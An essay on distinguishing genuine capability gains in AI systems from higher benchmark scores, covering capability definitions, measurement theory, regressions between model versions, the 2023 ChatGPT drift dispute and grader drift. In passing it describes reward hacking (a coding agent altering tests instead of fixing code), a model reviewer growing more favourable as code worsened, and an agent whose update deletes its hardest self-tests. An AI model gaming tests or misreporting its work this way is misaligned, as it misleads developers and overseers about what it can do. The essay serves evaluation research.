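# Telling real capability gains in AI systems from better scores on tests

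## What do a benchmark score and a capability have to do with each other?

Developers of AI systems report progress mostly as scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. When a new model scores higher than its predecessor, people usually conclude that it has become more capable. A capability is something a system would reliably succeed at if someone set it up properly and directed it to do it. The score is a proxy for capability, meaning a measurable quantity that people use in its place. The two often rise together, but a system may also score higher without being able to do anything new, or gain an ability that the tests in use miss. A developer deciding whether to keep a change to a system, or a regulator deciding whether a model has become dangerous, needs to know which of these has happened.

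### From training to a score

Most such systems are built around a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it gets better at predicting how each text continues in a huge collection of books, web pages and source code. The resulting model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every possible next token, and a selection rule picks one. The rule usually involves chance, so the model can answer a question correctly on one run and get it wrong on the next.

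In reinforcement learning, the next stage of training, the model attempts tasks, and a program or another model gives each attempt a numerical reward. Training then adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. For coding tasks, the reward can come from running the model's program against tests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it comes from a second model trained to predict which of two outputs people prefer. In both cases, training strengthens whatever earned the reward, whether or not the developers intended it.

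A model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent that can act over many steps, developers surround it with a scaffold of prompts, tools, memory and control code. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, describes a common scaffold in which a controller program builds a prompt, asks the model for a candidate answer, checks the candidate against tests, and then either returns it or tries again. People who disagree about whether "the model" knows something may be using the word differently, some for the weights alone and others for the whole workflow. Sunehag therefore proposes deciding what counts as part of the system before comparing anything. A hint that the controller writes is the system's own work if the controller is part of the system, and outside help otherwise.

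*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains how a benchmark turns an agent's work into a score. Each attempt at a task is a trial. A grader scores the trial from either the transcript (the full record of what the agent wrote and did) or the outcome (the state in which the agent left its environment). An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. The grader can be a piece of code, another language model working from a rubric, or a person. Code is cheap to run and gives the same result every time, but it often fails valid answers that its author did not foresee. The benchmark score is the average of the grader's results over all tasks and trials.

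Grading errors can make a score too low or too high. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the answer the grader expected. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical computer tasks, found tests that checked for a script at a file path the instructions never mentioned. In both cases the score understates what the system can do. When scores rise, the concern is that they overstate it. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real bugs and the grader runs the project's own tests, language models went from 40% to over 80% in one year, but that increase alone does not show how much more software work they can do.

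### Succeeding when it "tries"

How a benchmark score relates to a capability depends on what it means to have a capability. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, gives the most careful account. It uses the example of Kevin, who is asked to tell Ming vases from forgeries. If Kevin gets one vase right, he may have been lucky, so having the ability requires success across a range of cases. If he does badly in a dark room, he may still have the ability but be hindered by the lighting. If he gets every vase right because he has already seen them all with their labels, his perfect record is evidence that he can recognise those vases, but not that he can detect forgeries.

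On a simple definition, a model can do something if it reliably succeeds under at least some conditions. This accounts for lucky successes and for failures caused by poor conditions, but not for memorized answers. Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition from an old idea about human ability, that a person can do something if she would do it if she tried. In their version, a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions (a way of wording the prompt, a sampling setting, a scaffold), its output reliably succeeds at X across the relevant questions whenever the best explanation of that output is that the model is directed at doing X.

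"Trying" here is a claim about what best explains an output, and it does not require a will or an intention. One can test the claim by changing the input. If a model answers 57 when asked "what is 23 + 34" because it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "what is" becomes "what is the sum of". If an instruction before the question tells the model to output 57 whatever comes next, the answer is still correct but no longer changes with the numbers. Adding is then a bad explanation of the answer, so the success is not evidence that the model can add.

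Researchers were running tests of this kind before anyone gave a philosophical account of them. Harding and Sharadin cite work on BERT, an early language model that did well on benchmarks for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from three crude rules of thumb, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell on examples built so that these rules gave wrong answers. They also cite a study of causal reasoning which found that GPT-4 had largely memorised the test set.

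Harding and Sharadin's protocol for evaluators follows from the definition. The evaluator runs many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that fail the test for trying, and checks whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest. The conditional analysis also makes sense of some familiar facts about language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model much less likely to produce hate speech, yet a cleverly worded prompt or a little further training brings it back. On this analysis, the model kept the ability, and the training changed only how often it tries. Showing a model a few worked examples likewise helps it try the right task, whereas having it write out its reasoning makes it more likely to succeed once it is trying. Evaluators call the work of getting a model to show what it can do "elicitation". Harding and Sharadin conclude that a fair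 comparison gives each model the conditions that suit it best, which may mean different prompts for different models.

The definition sets no threshold for reliability, and probably should not, because the required reliability depends on the use. For hate speech, a single situation in which the model produces it may be cause for concern. A customer-service agent must succeed far more consistently. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. "The model can do X" is best read as shorthand for a success rate on some range of questions, under some conditions. The number of outputs the evaluator had to discard also matters. If the model attempts only a narrow range of the questions, the results are weak evidence about the others.

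The account has weaknesses, most of which Harding and Sharadin concede. Changing the input cannot distinguish between two explanations that always predict the same output. In translation, almost any change to the input is relevant, so the half of the test that depends on irrelevant changes can hardly be applied. Nobody knows exactly how much a memorised text must be reworded before a model can no longer rely on memory. The account also has trouble with an imaginary model trained so well that no prompt could make it try to produce hate speech. Most people would say it had lost the ability, though it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. In some of these cases, researchers may have to look at the model's internal computations. These problems don't undermine the most important requirement for judging gains, that a success counts only if the system achieved it by doing the task.

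### The score as evidence

Even with the definition in hand, an evaluator sees only scores. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a benchmark result is therefore evidence for an inference about capability and never a direct reading of it. The inference needs a theory of how ability produces answers, and most evaluators use one without stating it. Whoever reports average accuracy has adopted classical test theory, on which an observed score φ is a true score θ plus a random error ε:

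φ = θ + ε, where ε averages out to zero and does not depend on θ.

Psychologists and educational testers have other ways of relating ability to test answers. In item response theory, the chance of a right answer depends on the test-taker's ability, the question's difficulty, and how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. In skill-mastery models, a test-taker either has or lacks each of several skills, and each question requires some of them. These models also allow for slips by test-takers who have the skills and lucky guesses by those who lack them.

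Suppose an AI model scores 80% on a test of 100 arithmetic questions. It gets all 80 addition-only questions right and misses all 20 that also need subtraction, such as 3 + 4 − 1. An evaluator who averages the results will estimate its arithmetic ability at about 0.8, while one who uses a skill-mastery model will conclude that it can add but can't subtract. If half the questions on the next test involve subtraction, the evaluator who averages will expect a score near 80%, and the one who uses the skill-mastery model will expect a score near 50%.

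Jo and Wilson found differences of this sort when they tested seven open-source models on eight tasks. Simple averages and item response theory gave mostly the same rankings. But one Qwen model had the same accuracy on two tasks and a clearly higher estimated ability on one of them, because that task had harder questions.

They also doubt that the errors are random in the way these theories require. Small changes in phrasing, sampling settings or earlier conversation shift a language model's performance systematically. A typical benchmark has one phrasing of each question, often from the same few writers, so adding questions does not average out the effect of phrasing.

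Some engineers would reply that a benchmark is a tool for quick iteration, and that a simple average is good enough if it tracks what users experience. Jo and Wilson accept such uses but want the assumptions stated, since people later quote the scores in very different contexts. That seems right. A team choosing between two prompts may need only a ranking, but anyone claiming that a model's ability has grown needs to explain what the points measure. The richer theories do take more work, because somebody has to estimate how difficult each question is or decide which skills it requires, and mistakes about those skills will lead to wrong conclusions that look precise.

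Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. Philosophers disagree about what links a test to an ability, and Freiesleben (2026) compares three accounts in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. On the causal account, the ability exists inside the system and differences in it cause differences in scores. On the inferential account, validity depends on whether the evidence justifies how people use the score. The nomological account, which Freiesleben prefers for language models, identifies an ability by its relations to other abilities, so that reasoning, for example, should go together with working memory. Freiesleben thinks the causal account is too demanding for now, because researchers who study the insides of models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition,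 and nothing that corresponds to reasoning in general.

### The view that there is nothing behind the score

One could also argue that there is no link to look for, because a capability is nothing more than what the benchmark measures. The physicist Percy Bridgman came to think this way partly out of necessity. His laboratory reached pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone had produced before, all known gauges broke down, and he had to devise new measures. In 1927 he wrote, "We mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) traces how others turned that remark into a general doctrine, with psychologists among the most enthusiastic. The doctrine still has defenders in psychology. In *Intelligence is what the intelligence test measures. Seriously*, van der Maas and colleagues (2014) argue that if general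 intelligence is only an index with no causal role, then a test score is just a weighted sum, and choosing between such sums is a practical matter.

Some AI researchers hold versions of the same view. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) treats capability as "what the AI system can do under a stated evaluation protocol". In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose evaluating a model by its expected performance across an environment of tasks, without assuming that an underlying trait called intelligence explains that performance.

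The advantage of defining a capability by its test is that anyone can repeat a stated protocol and check the result, and nobody has to argue about hidden properties that no instrument detects. But in the strict version of this view, it makes no sense to ask whether a test is valid, because the test defines what it measures. If a model memorises the answers and goes from 60% to 95%, its capability has by definition grown. Each new test also defines a new concept, so when the questions change, the old and new scores no longer measure the same thing. Bridgman allowed two methods to share a name where their results agreed, and he later admitted that his famous statement of the view went too far.

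The version from Dhar and colleagues avoids most of these problems. Their environment contains many more tasks than any benchmark, so a model that has memorised the benchmark will do badly on the rest, and the benchmark score is again an estimate of performance on a larger set of tasks. They also look beyond the average score, since a system that fails only trivial tasks can have the same average as one that fails only the hardest. They still differ from Harding and Sharadin over models that could do something but don't. A model that refuses every request for hate speech scores zero, so someone who counts only performance has to say that it lacks the capability. That is the wrong answer for safety purposes, because the next user may find a prompt that works. The conditional analysis therefore gives the better account of what a capability is, though the operational practice of writing down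 the protocol is more useful for reporting one.

Several common problems can make a benchmark score a poor measure of the intended capability, the ability that the evaluation's designers set out to measure. Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Reward hacking occurs when a system gets a high reward or score in a way its designers did not intend, such as when a coding agent alters the tests instead of fixing the program. Evaluation gaming is a broader term for anything the developers or the model do that raises a score without improving the intended capability. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target.

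*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that one of the central functions of benchmarks is to give developers an explicit target to optimise. It lists two conditions for a high score to indicate broader ability: the model must not have trained on the benchmark's data, and it must have learned the concepts the benchmark is about. For the first condition, developers can at least search their training data for copies of the test. The second is harder to check, because a model that has never seen the questions can still find a shortcut to the answers, as BERT did.

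## When does a change in an AI system count as an improvement?

Developers often change AI systems by retraining the weights, rewriting a prompt or giving an agent a new tool. The system then behaves differently, but it may not have improved. Philosophers of science have long debated a similar question about when a change in scientific theories counts as progress. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002), Ilkka Niiniluoto treats "change" and "development" as neutral descriptions and "progress" as an evaluation. Calling the step from A to B progress means claiming that B is better than A by some standard, so a record of what happened is not enough to show that there was progress.

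Some AI researchers define improvement in the neutral way. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as an operation in which an agent uses signals from its own activity to make lasting changes to its weights or scaffold. The paper's formula does not require the new agent to be better than the old one, so an agent that misread its own errors and permanently deleted a useful tool would satisfy it. The paper also describes a much stricter idea, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. This theoretical design from 2003 rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected future reward. It combines a standard (expected reward) with a requirement for proof. A definition of improvement needs a standard, but it doesn't have to specify how people find out whether a system has met it.

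### Better at what, and compared with what

Dellsén (2021), in *Understanding scientific progress*, makes several distinctions that also apply to AI. A development can be progress on one topic and regress on another, so Dellsén starts with progress on a particular topic and treats overall progress as the sum of gains and losses across topics. Progress also comes in degrees. Tycho Brahe's model of the solar system, in which the sun circles the earth and the other planets circle the sun, would arguably have been an improvement on Ptolemy's, but a smaller one than Kepler's. Some changes only promote progress, by making later improvements more likely. Dellsén's example is a new concept that scientists later use to state a better theory. Similarly, cleaning an AI system's training data may lead to a more capable model next year, but it doesn't make the current model more capable.

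Dellsén points out that progress on a scientific topic does not necessarily make the world better. This matters at least as much for AI, where a model can get better at breaking into computer networks. A developer and a regulator can agree that this capability has grown but disagree about whether that is good.

Evaluators can also compare a system with an earlier version or with a goal. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Niiniluoto illustrates the first with a pianist who wants to keep getting better and compares her playing with her own past playing, and the second with a traveller to San Francisco who measures the distance left. An agent whose success rate on refund requests rises from 80% to 88% has improved on its predecessor, but if the company needs 95% before it will let the agent work alone, neither version is good enough.

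### Why a better score is not enough

In the best-known definition of machine learning, given by Tom Mitchell in 1997, a program learns if experience E improves its performance on a class of tasks T, as measured by P. The definition requires people to name the tasks and say how to score them. But P can be anything measurable, including the share of answers that match a key the program has memorised. A gain on that measure can reasonably be called learning, but the definition leaves it to whoever picks P to judge whether P measures the ability they care about.

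*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) builds on Mitchell's definition. It defines a genuine improvement as one that strengthens the intended capabilities, and a sustained improvement as one that preserves those gains through later use and updates. A developer who claims a genuine improvement must compare the system before and after the change under declared conditions, and cannot rely on a proxy score alone. In one case the paper cites, reviews written by a model became more favourable while the code under review got worse. That system improved if the performance measure P is the reviewer's verdict, but declined if the intended capability is writing good code. *BRIDGE* (2026) uses "false improvement" for a related failure, in which an update raises the score on the data used to choose it but not on other data.

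Showing that an improvement is sustained takes more evidence. Pu and colleagues ask whether later versions have inherited the change, whether they use it, and whether the gain remains when they are tested again. The second requirement matters because agents sometimes write useful new instructions for themselves and then fail to follow them.

### A working definition

These ideas fit together into a definition with three conditions. A change from an old system to a new one is a genuine improvement in a capability if:

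1. one can match the two systems, and the measure applied to them, before and after the change;
2. the new system has more of the intended capability than the old one over a named range of tasks; and
3. the increase meets a standard that whoever makes the claim has stated.

A sustained improvement is a genuine improvement that survives later use and later updates.

The requirement to match systems comes from Sunehag, who fixes four things before comparing them: the boundary of the system, the inputs it may receive, the evaluator that scores its output, and the rule for counting its work. The idea of an intended capability comes from Pu and colleagues, the need to say which tasks or topic the claim is about comes from Mitchell and Dellsén, and the standard comes from Niiniluoto. None of them states the three conditions together, and the combination is this report's proposal, not an established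 definition in the field.

Each condition can fail while the others hold. If developers switch to a more lenient grader as a model becomes more capable, the rise in its score is weak evidence of how much the model improved, because the old and new scores were graded differently. A model that has memorised the answers may score higher than its predecessor on the same test without having more of the intended capability. And a model may get better at most of its work but lose some old skills, breaking its developer's promise to customers that nothing would get worse.

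The third condition is useful even though developers can choose a standard that their new model happens to satisfy, because they have to say which standard they chose. For example, if a developer claims only that a new model is better on average, a customer who needs it to be never worse than the old one can see that the claim doesn't cover this.

A harder objection is that nobody can observe the intended capability directly, so nobody can ever check the second condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Larry Laudan rejected truth as a goal of science on similar grounds, holding that people must be able to recognise a rational goal when they reach it. Niiniluoto thinks this is too strict, because people can reasonably pursue a goal if they have decent indicators of progress towards it. On this view, real progress, which may occur without anyone knowing,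 is distinct from progress as it appears on the available evidence. The working definition refers to real improvement, so an evaluator can be justified in reporting an improvement and still be wrong.

### Subtracting the losses

An increase is a net movement in one direction, but it is easy to set up a measure that ignores direction. Mittal and Gupta (2026) study this problem in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, for agents that earn reward by learning. Schmidhuber had proposed rewarding an agent whenever it gets better at predicting or compressing its experience. This reward seemed trustworthy because it appeared to depend only on learning, and Mittal and Gupta work out the conditions under which it does.

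They measure the agent with a loss, a number that is lower when its predictions are better. They compute it on a sealed audit, meaning test material that the agent can neither choose nor alter. If L(θ) is the audit loss of the agent in state θ, the reward at step t is the signed decrease:

r(t) = L(θ at t − 1) − L(θ at t)

The agent gains reward when its loss falls and pays it back when its loss rises. Suppose the loss on four successive tests is 1.0, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8. Three ways of paying for progress give three different totals:

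| Step | Pay for any change | Pay for decreases only | Signed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 1.0 to 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Only the signed total equals the overall fall in the loss, from 1.0 to 0.8. An agent rewarded only for decreases could forget and relearn the same thing indefinitely, collecting another 0.2 each time. The example also shows that an improvement can be genuine without being sustained, since the first step's gain on the audit was real but had disappeared by the next test.

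The signed total is right in general because the intermediate terms cancel. Over T steps:

r(1) + r(2) + … + r(T) = L(θ at 0) − L(θ at T)

Mittal and Gupta's theorem rests on three assumptions. The audit loss must stay the same function throughout, increases in the loss must lower the agent's total reward, and the loss must have a lower bound. The total reward can then never exceed the starting loss minus that bound, so no agent can accumulate reward indefinitely while its audit performance stays the same. The proof is only a couple of lines long, and the more useful part of the work shows what happens when an assumption fails.

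These demonstrations used small grid puzzles. When the agent was rewarded only for decreases in audit loss, it accumulated a reward of about 1.4 even though its audit loss ended slightly higher than it began. When it was scored on data it had selected itself, its apparent progress was about 40 times its progress on the audit. The demonstrations also tested a common alternative that rewards an agent for prediction errors, on the theory that surprises are worth exploring. That agent used half of its training samples on pure noise, which is impossible to predict, compared with 22% for an agent given signed audit rewards.

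A real audit contains a finite number of questions, and a model can do better on those questions than on the wider material they represent. Suppose the measured loss is never more than Δ away from the true loss, for any model the agent could become. The total measured reward can then exceed the true improvement by at most 2Δ, with one Δ for the error at the start and one for the error at the end. The number of steps in between makes no difference. If the agent can become only one of N models, specified before anyone draws the n questions, and the loss lies between 0 and R, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

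Δ ≤ R × √( ln(2N/δ) / 2n )

Halving this bound takes four times as many questions. The guarantee is worthless for a model flexible enough to memorise the audit, because Δ is then large. Mittal and Gupta trained a model directly on a reusable audit of 24 items. Its measured loss improved by 2.39, while its loss on fresh items got worse by 1.50. In another test, an attacker who saw only the scores, not the items, and could request scores thousands of times, built up 3.24 of false progress, about twice the 1.64 that the bound allowed. Rounding the released scores stopped the attack.

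None of this guarantees that the audit measures the right thing, as Mittal and Gupta acknowledge. Their loss depends on how much probability a model gives to the right answer, so it can fall when the model's confidence becomes better calibrated, even if it gets the same questions right. Signed accounting on a fixed audit gets the direction of change right for whatever the audit measures, but whether the intended capability moved in the same direction depends on the audit's construct validity.

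### When a new model gains some tasks and loses others

A single loss can only go up or down, but a new model can do better than an old one on some tasks and worse on others. Suppose the old model solves 70 of 100 tasks and the new one solves 76, gaining 14 and losing 8. Both models then solve the same 62 tasks and fail the same 16. This example treats the results as exact for now, ignoring the possibility that the six-task difference is due to luck.

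*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) calls the 14 gains positive flips and the 8 losses negative flips. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines the negative flip rate as the share of the old model's successes that the new model fails, which here is 8 out of 70, or 11.4%.

Losses of this size are realistic. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined language models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search query, and counted a regression wherever a newer version lost something the older one could do. The regression rate was 22.6% between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3.0. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5, it was 4.8% with one prompt and 11.5% with another. Upgrading from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 had a regression rate of 6.7%, but going back would lose 21.8% of Llama 3.1's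 correct judgments.

Whether the new model in the example is an improvement depends on the standard:

| Standard | Old model | New model | Is the new model an improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve everything the old model solved, and more | 70 solved | 8 of those lost | No |
| Lose at most 5% of what the old model solved | 70 solved | 11.4% of those lost | No |
| Plain average | 70.0% | 76.0% | Yes |
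| Average, if users need each lost task twice as often as any other | 72.2% | 70.4% | No, it is worse |
| Average, if users need each lost task half as often as any other | 68.8% | 79.2% | Yes |

The strictest of these standards is task-by-task dominance. The new model fails it because of the 8 lost tasks, but the old model doesn't dominate the new one either, so the two are incomparable by this standard. Some philosophers defined scientific progress this strictly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Imre Lakatos required a new theory to keep all the unrefuted content of its predecessor and add to it. Thomas Kuhn thought that a scientific revolution keeps a relatively large part of the old theory's power to solve problems, but not all of it. Philosophers call the problems that the old theory could solve and the new one can't "Kuhn-losses".

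Dominance lets us compare models without deciding how much each task matters. If the new model dominates the old one, no choice of weights can put the old one ahead, whereas some choice will if it doesn't. But one model rarely dominates another. Sunehag uses a dominance relation to compare what systems achieve with a given amount of work, and there too, systems with advantages on different tasks can remain incomparable.

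Engineers therefore often relax this requirement. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes "regression-free" updates, in which the trainer keeps the negative flip rate at zero or below a fixed maximum. The new model in the example would pass if the maximum were 15% but fail if it were 5%. Pu and colleagues point out that such rules protect only the skills somebody tests, so an update may still damage others unnoticed.

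Any two models can be compared by their plain average scores, but the comparison reflects only the difference between gains and losses. A model that gains 6 tasks and loses none has the same average as one that gains 30 and loses 24, although the second would unpleasantly surprise anyone who relied on the old model. *RAGFlip* (2026) makes this point about search components, where a better average can hide losses on individual queries.

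Weighting tasks by how often users need them can reverse the result. If users need each of the 8 lost tasks w times as often as any other task, the new model's net advantage is 14 − 8w, which is positive only when w is below 1.75. At w = 2, the old model succeeds on 78 of every 108 requests and the new one on 76, so the new model is worse for these users.

Taking the plain average is also a choice of weights. It counts every task equally, so the weight each kind of work gets depends on how the designers divided it into tasks. Laudan's theory of progress ran into the same difficulty. It scores a scientific theory by the number and importance of the problems it solves, minus those it creates, and so needs a way of counting problems. Newton's mechanics gives the orbit of Mars, which could count as one solved problem or as infinitely many, one for the planet's position at each moment. Likewise,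 if the benchmark's designers had written two versions of each of the 8 lost tasks, the plain average would have favoured the old model by 78 to 76.

Comparison gets harder with several models and several kinds of score. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) belongs to a line of work that treats each task or metric as a voter who ranks the models. Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, no rule for combining rankings can satisfy all of a short list of conditions that each look reasonable. Researchers who want a single ranking have to give up one of the conditions or show that the rankings from their tasks or metrics agree closely enough to avoid the problem.

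The standard should depend on the decision. A company that swaps the model inside a working product should weight tasks by how often its customers need them, and should probably limit the losses too, since people notice when something that used to work stops working. A laboratory that reports general progress can use the average if it publishes the losses alongside it. A government worried about dangerous capabilities should look mainly at the 14 gains, because the eight losses don't make a model with a new dangerous capability any safer. In every case, whoever makes the decision should choose the standard before seeing the results, because anyone who already knows which tasks the new model lost can find weights to support either conclusion.

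## Are the system and the measure the same before and after?

The first condition for a genuine improvement is continuity, meaning that the system and the measure before the change can be matched to those after it. Developers often change both at once, for example by releasing a new model under an old product name and reporting its score on a revised benchmark. The comparison may still be sound, but someone has to work out what stayed the same.

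### What counts as the same system

An AI product has weights, a scaffold and a name, and any of these can change while the others stay the same. If a coding agent scores higher after its developer adds a better search tool, the agent has improved but its weights have not. If a company puts a new model into its existing customer-service software, a higher score shows that the new model works better inside that software, though the model might do worse elsewhere. If a chatbot's developer replaces everything except the name, the two scores describe what customers got from the product at two different times.

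In an old philosophical puzzle, a ship's planks are replaced one by one until none of the original wood is left. Whether it is still the same ship depends on whether one cares about its material, its form or its unbroken history. *Deconstructing Superintelligence* (Perrier, 2026) applies the puzzle to AI systems that modify themselves. With ordinary software, people outside the program decide whether it is still the same one, using version-control records, deployment procedures and cryptographic signatures. If a system can rewrite the tests people use to recognise it, they have no fixed reference for deciding this unless someone keeps one that the system cannot change.

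Perrier's argument treats three things as mathematical operations: the update U, the tests D by which the system tells its own features apart, and the system's description of itself R. The question is whether it matters if the system describes itself before or after updating. The commutator [U, R] = UR − RU is zero when the order makes no difference. If R is built from D, together with operations that the update leaves alone, then

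[U, R] = a sum of terms of the form A[U, D]B.

An update that interferes with the tests therefore usually interferes with the self-description too, unless the effects cancel out. Suppose an agent describes itself as a reliable coder because its code passes its own tests, and an update then deletes the hardest tests. The agent may still describe itself as reliable, but "reliable" now means passing an easier set of tests.

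Perrier concludes that the identity of such a system depends on a frame, a choice of what to treat as fixed. We may count one continuing system if we consider only its behaviour, but several over the same history if we also consider the tests it applies to itself. If the system makes copies that develop separately, we need an outside rule to decide which copy is its successor.

The theorem applies only to systems that describe themselves through such tests. It also concerns what a system can establish with its own resources. Human evaluators can usually keep a copy of the old version and a set of tests that the system can't edit. For them, the theorem implies only that they have to choose a frame and state it, much as Sunehag asks them to fix the boundary of the system before comparing anything.

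The choice of frame also affects what we can say has improved. If a developer trains a new model from scratch and retires the old one, the product line has improved, but the old model has not become more capable. The field has progressed too if nobody had such a capable model before, but not if the developer was only catching up with a competitor. If the developer instead continues training the old weights, it is more natural to say that the system itself improved.

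Both cases can satisfy the working definition, and a customer may not care which of them happened. The difference matters to anyone who wants to know whether a training method works, because that requires versions with a common starting point. It also matters for claims about self-improvement, since a replacement designed by engineers is not evidence that the old system could improve itself. Pu and colleagues recommend recording each version's parents and the components it inherited, so that others could check which of these claims the evidence supports.

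### Did ChatGPT get worse in 2023?

A dispute over ChatGPT shows how easily people can mistake a change for a decline. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT. One task was to think step by step and then say whether a number was prime. The first version of the study used 500 numbers, and Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4's accuracy had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many users already suspected that OpenAI had made the model worse, and they took the result as confirmation.

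Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), computer scientists at Princeton, replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model would have scored 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "composite". They tested 500 composite numbers and found that GPT-4 had almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June. GPT-3.5 had switched the other way. In most cases, no version did the calculation. Asked about 19,997, the March version of GPT-4 listed the possible prime factors up to 139 and asserted, without checking, that none of them divided it. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the model's default answer had changed, and that nothing in the study showed a loss of ability.

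Chen and colleagues then revised the test to include 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4 still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5 rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The March version of GPT-4 was therefore doing better than guessing. But they drew the composites from all those between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of these end in an even digit or a 5. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with small factors so that models couldn't use them as a shortcut. A program that answered "prime" unless the number ended in an even digit or a 5 would score about 84% on the revised test, the same as GPT-4 in March. The matching score doesn't prove that GPT-4 used this rule, but its transcripts include correct answers for 16,450 and 9,175, and a mistaken claim that 3 does not divide 4,323.

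The revised study also found that GPT-4's answers averaged 638 characters in March and fewer than four in June. It had stopped writing out its reasoning, even though the prompt asked for it. This mattered more on another task, counting the "happy numbers" in a short interval. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1.) GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, which is hard to explain by a different default answer. Yet when the prompt didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning, the March version scored about 27% and the June version about 32%. The June version was no worse at answering directly, but it no longer worked through the problem when asked.

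Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation was too narrow for the later results, but their distinction between ability and behaviour still holds. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the June version still had the ability if some other prompt could bring the reasoning back, and nobody had ruled that out. In an October 2023 talk, Narayanan and Kapoor said that slightly different prompts were needed. Nobody had shown that the ability was fully intact either, since testing one prompt can't show this.

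The decline was real for a business that had built its software around the old prompt. The system got worse between March and June if we count the prompt as part of it, but the study doesn't show whether the model got worse under its best conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor add that OpenAI kept old versions available for only a few months, which limits how long anyone can repeat such a comparison.

Part of the dispute was about the measure. Chen and colleagues also reported that GPT-4 had got worse at writing code, but in the first version of the study they checked only whether its whole answer would run as a program. The June version of GPT-4 added text around the code, so its answers failed even when the code was correct.

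### When the grader changes

Graders can also change over time. Many evaluations of open-ended work use a language model to judge the work against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Pu and colleagues warn that these graders can become more permissive while the systems they grade stay the same.

The rubric seems to matter more than the judge. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) reports that replacing the judge model changed the share of correct answers that passed by a few percentage points, while changing the content of the checks changed it by up to 98 percentage points. The judges all came from one model family, so the choice of judge might matter more with other models. The rule for combining checks can also have a large effect. If an answer must pass every check, and each check independently passes 95% of correct answers, deleting two of five checks would raise the share of correct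 answers that pass from about 77% to about 86% without any change in the answers.

Rubrics can drift unintentionally. *DecoEvo* (2026) compared ways of training a rubric-writing system alongside the system its rubrics grade. When updates to the rubric writer depended on the scores, its criteria matched held-out reference rubrics less well, scoring 5.3 to 6.3 points lower on a measure that penalizes both missing and superfluous criteria. The suggested explanation is that the rubric writer dropped difficult distinctions. Checking a revised rubric on a few familiar examples may not reveal such drift. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, one revision left every verdict on the calibration examples unchanged but cut the share of correct answers that passed on other examples from 95.8% to 70.8%.

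The usual repair is to rescore the old system under the new criteria. Here is an invented example:

| | Strict old grader | Lenient new grader |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60% | 73% |
| New model | 62% | 75% |

A developer who compares the scores each model received at its release will report a gain of 15 points. If the same grader scores both models, the gain is 2 points, whichever grader is used. The other 13 points come from the newer grader being more lenient.

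All four cells are worth filling in, as Pu and colleagues in effect recommend when they advise retesting the same saved versions under both evaluators. Suppose the gain were 2 points under the old grader and 10 under the new one. The new criteria would favour something that the new model does better, and someone would have to decide whether that belongs to the intended capability. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* gives one reason for suspicion, which is that a rubric revised by a model can absorb the preferences of that model's family. Rescoring every system with such a rubric is consistent, but the scores may all be biased towards those preferences.

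*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) ran this kind of check on 270 saved conversations with nine OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.4 Pro. The same judge scored the conversations under four versions of a rubric. Scores jumped by 2.30 to 2.51 points at GPT-4.1 under every version. They also fell slightly at GPT-4o each time, by 0.13 to 0.30 points. Readers can be fairly confident of the jump whichever version they prefer, but the size of the drop depends on the version.

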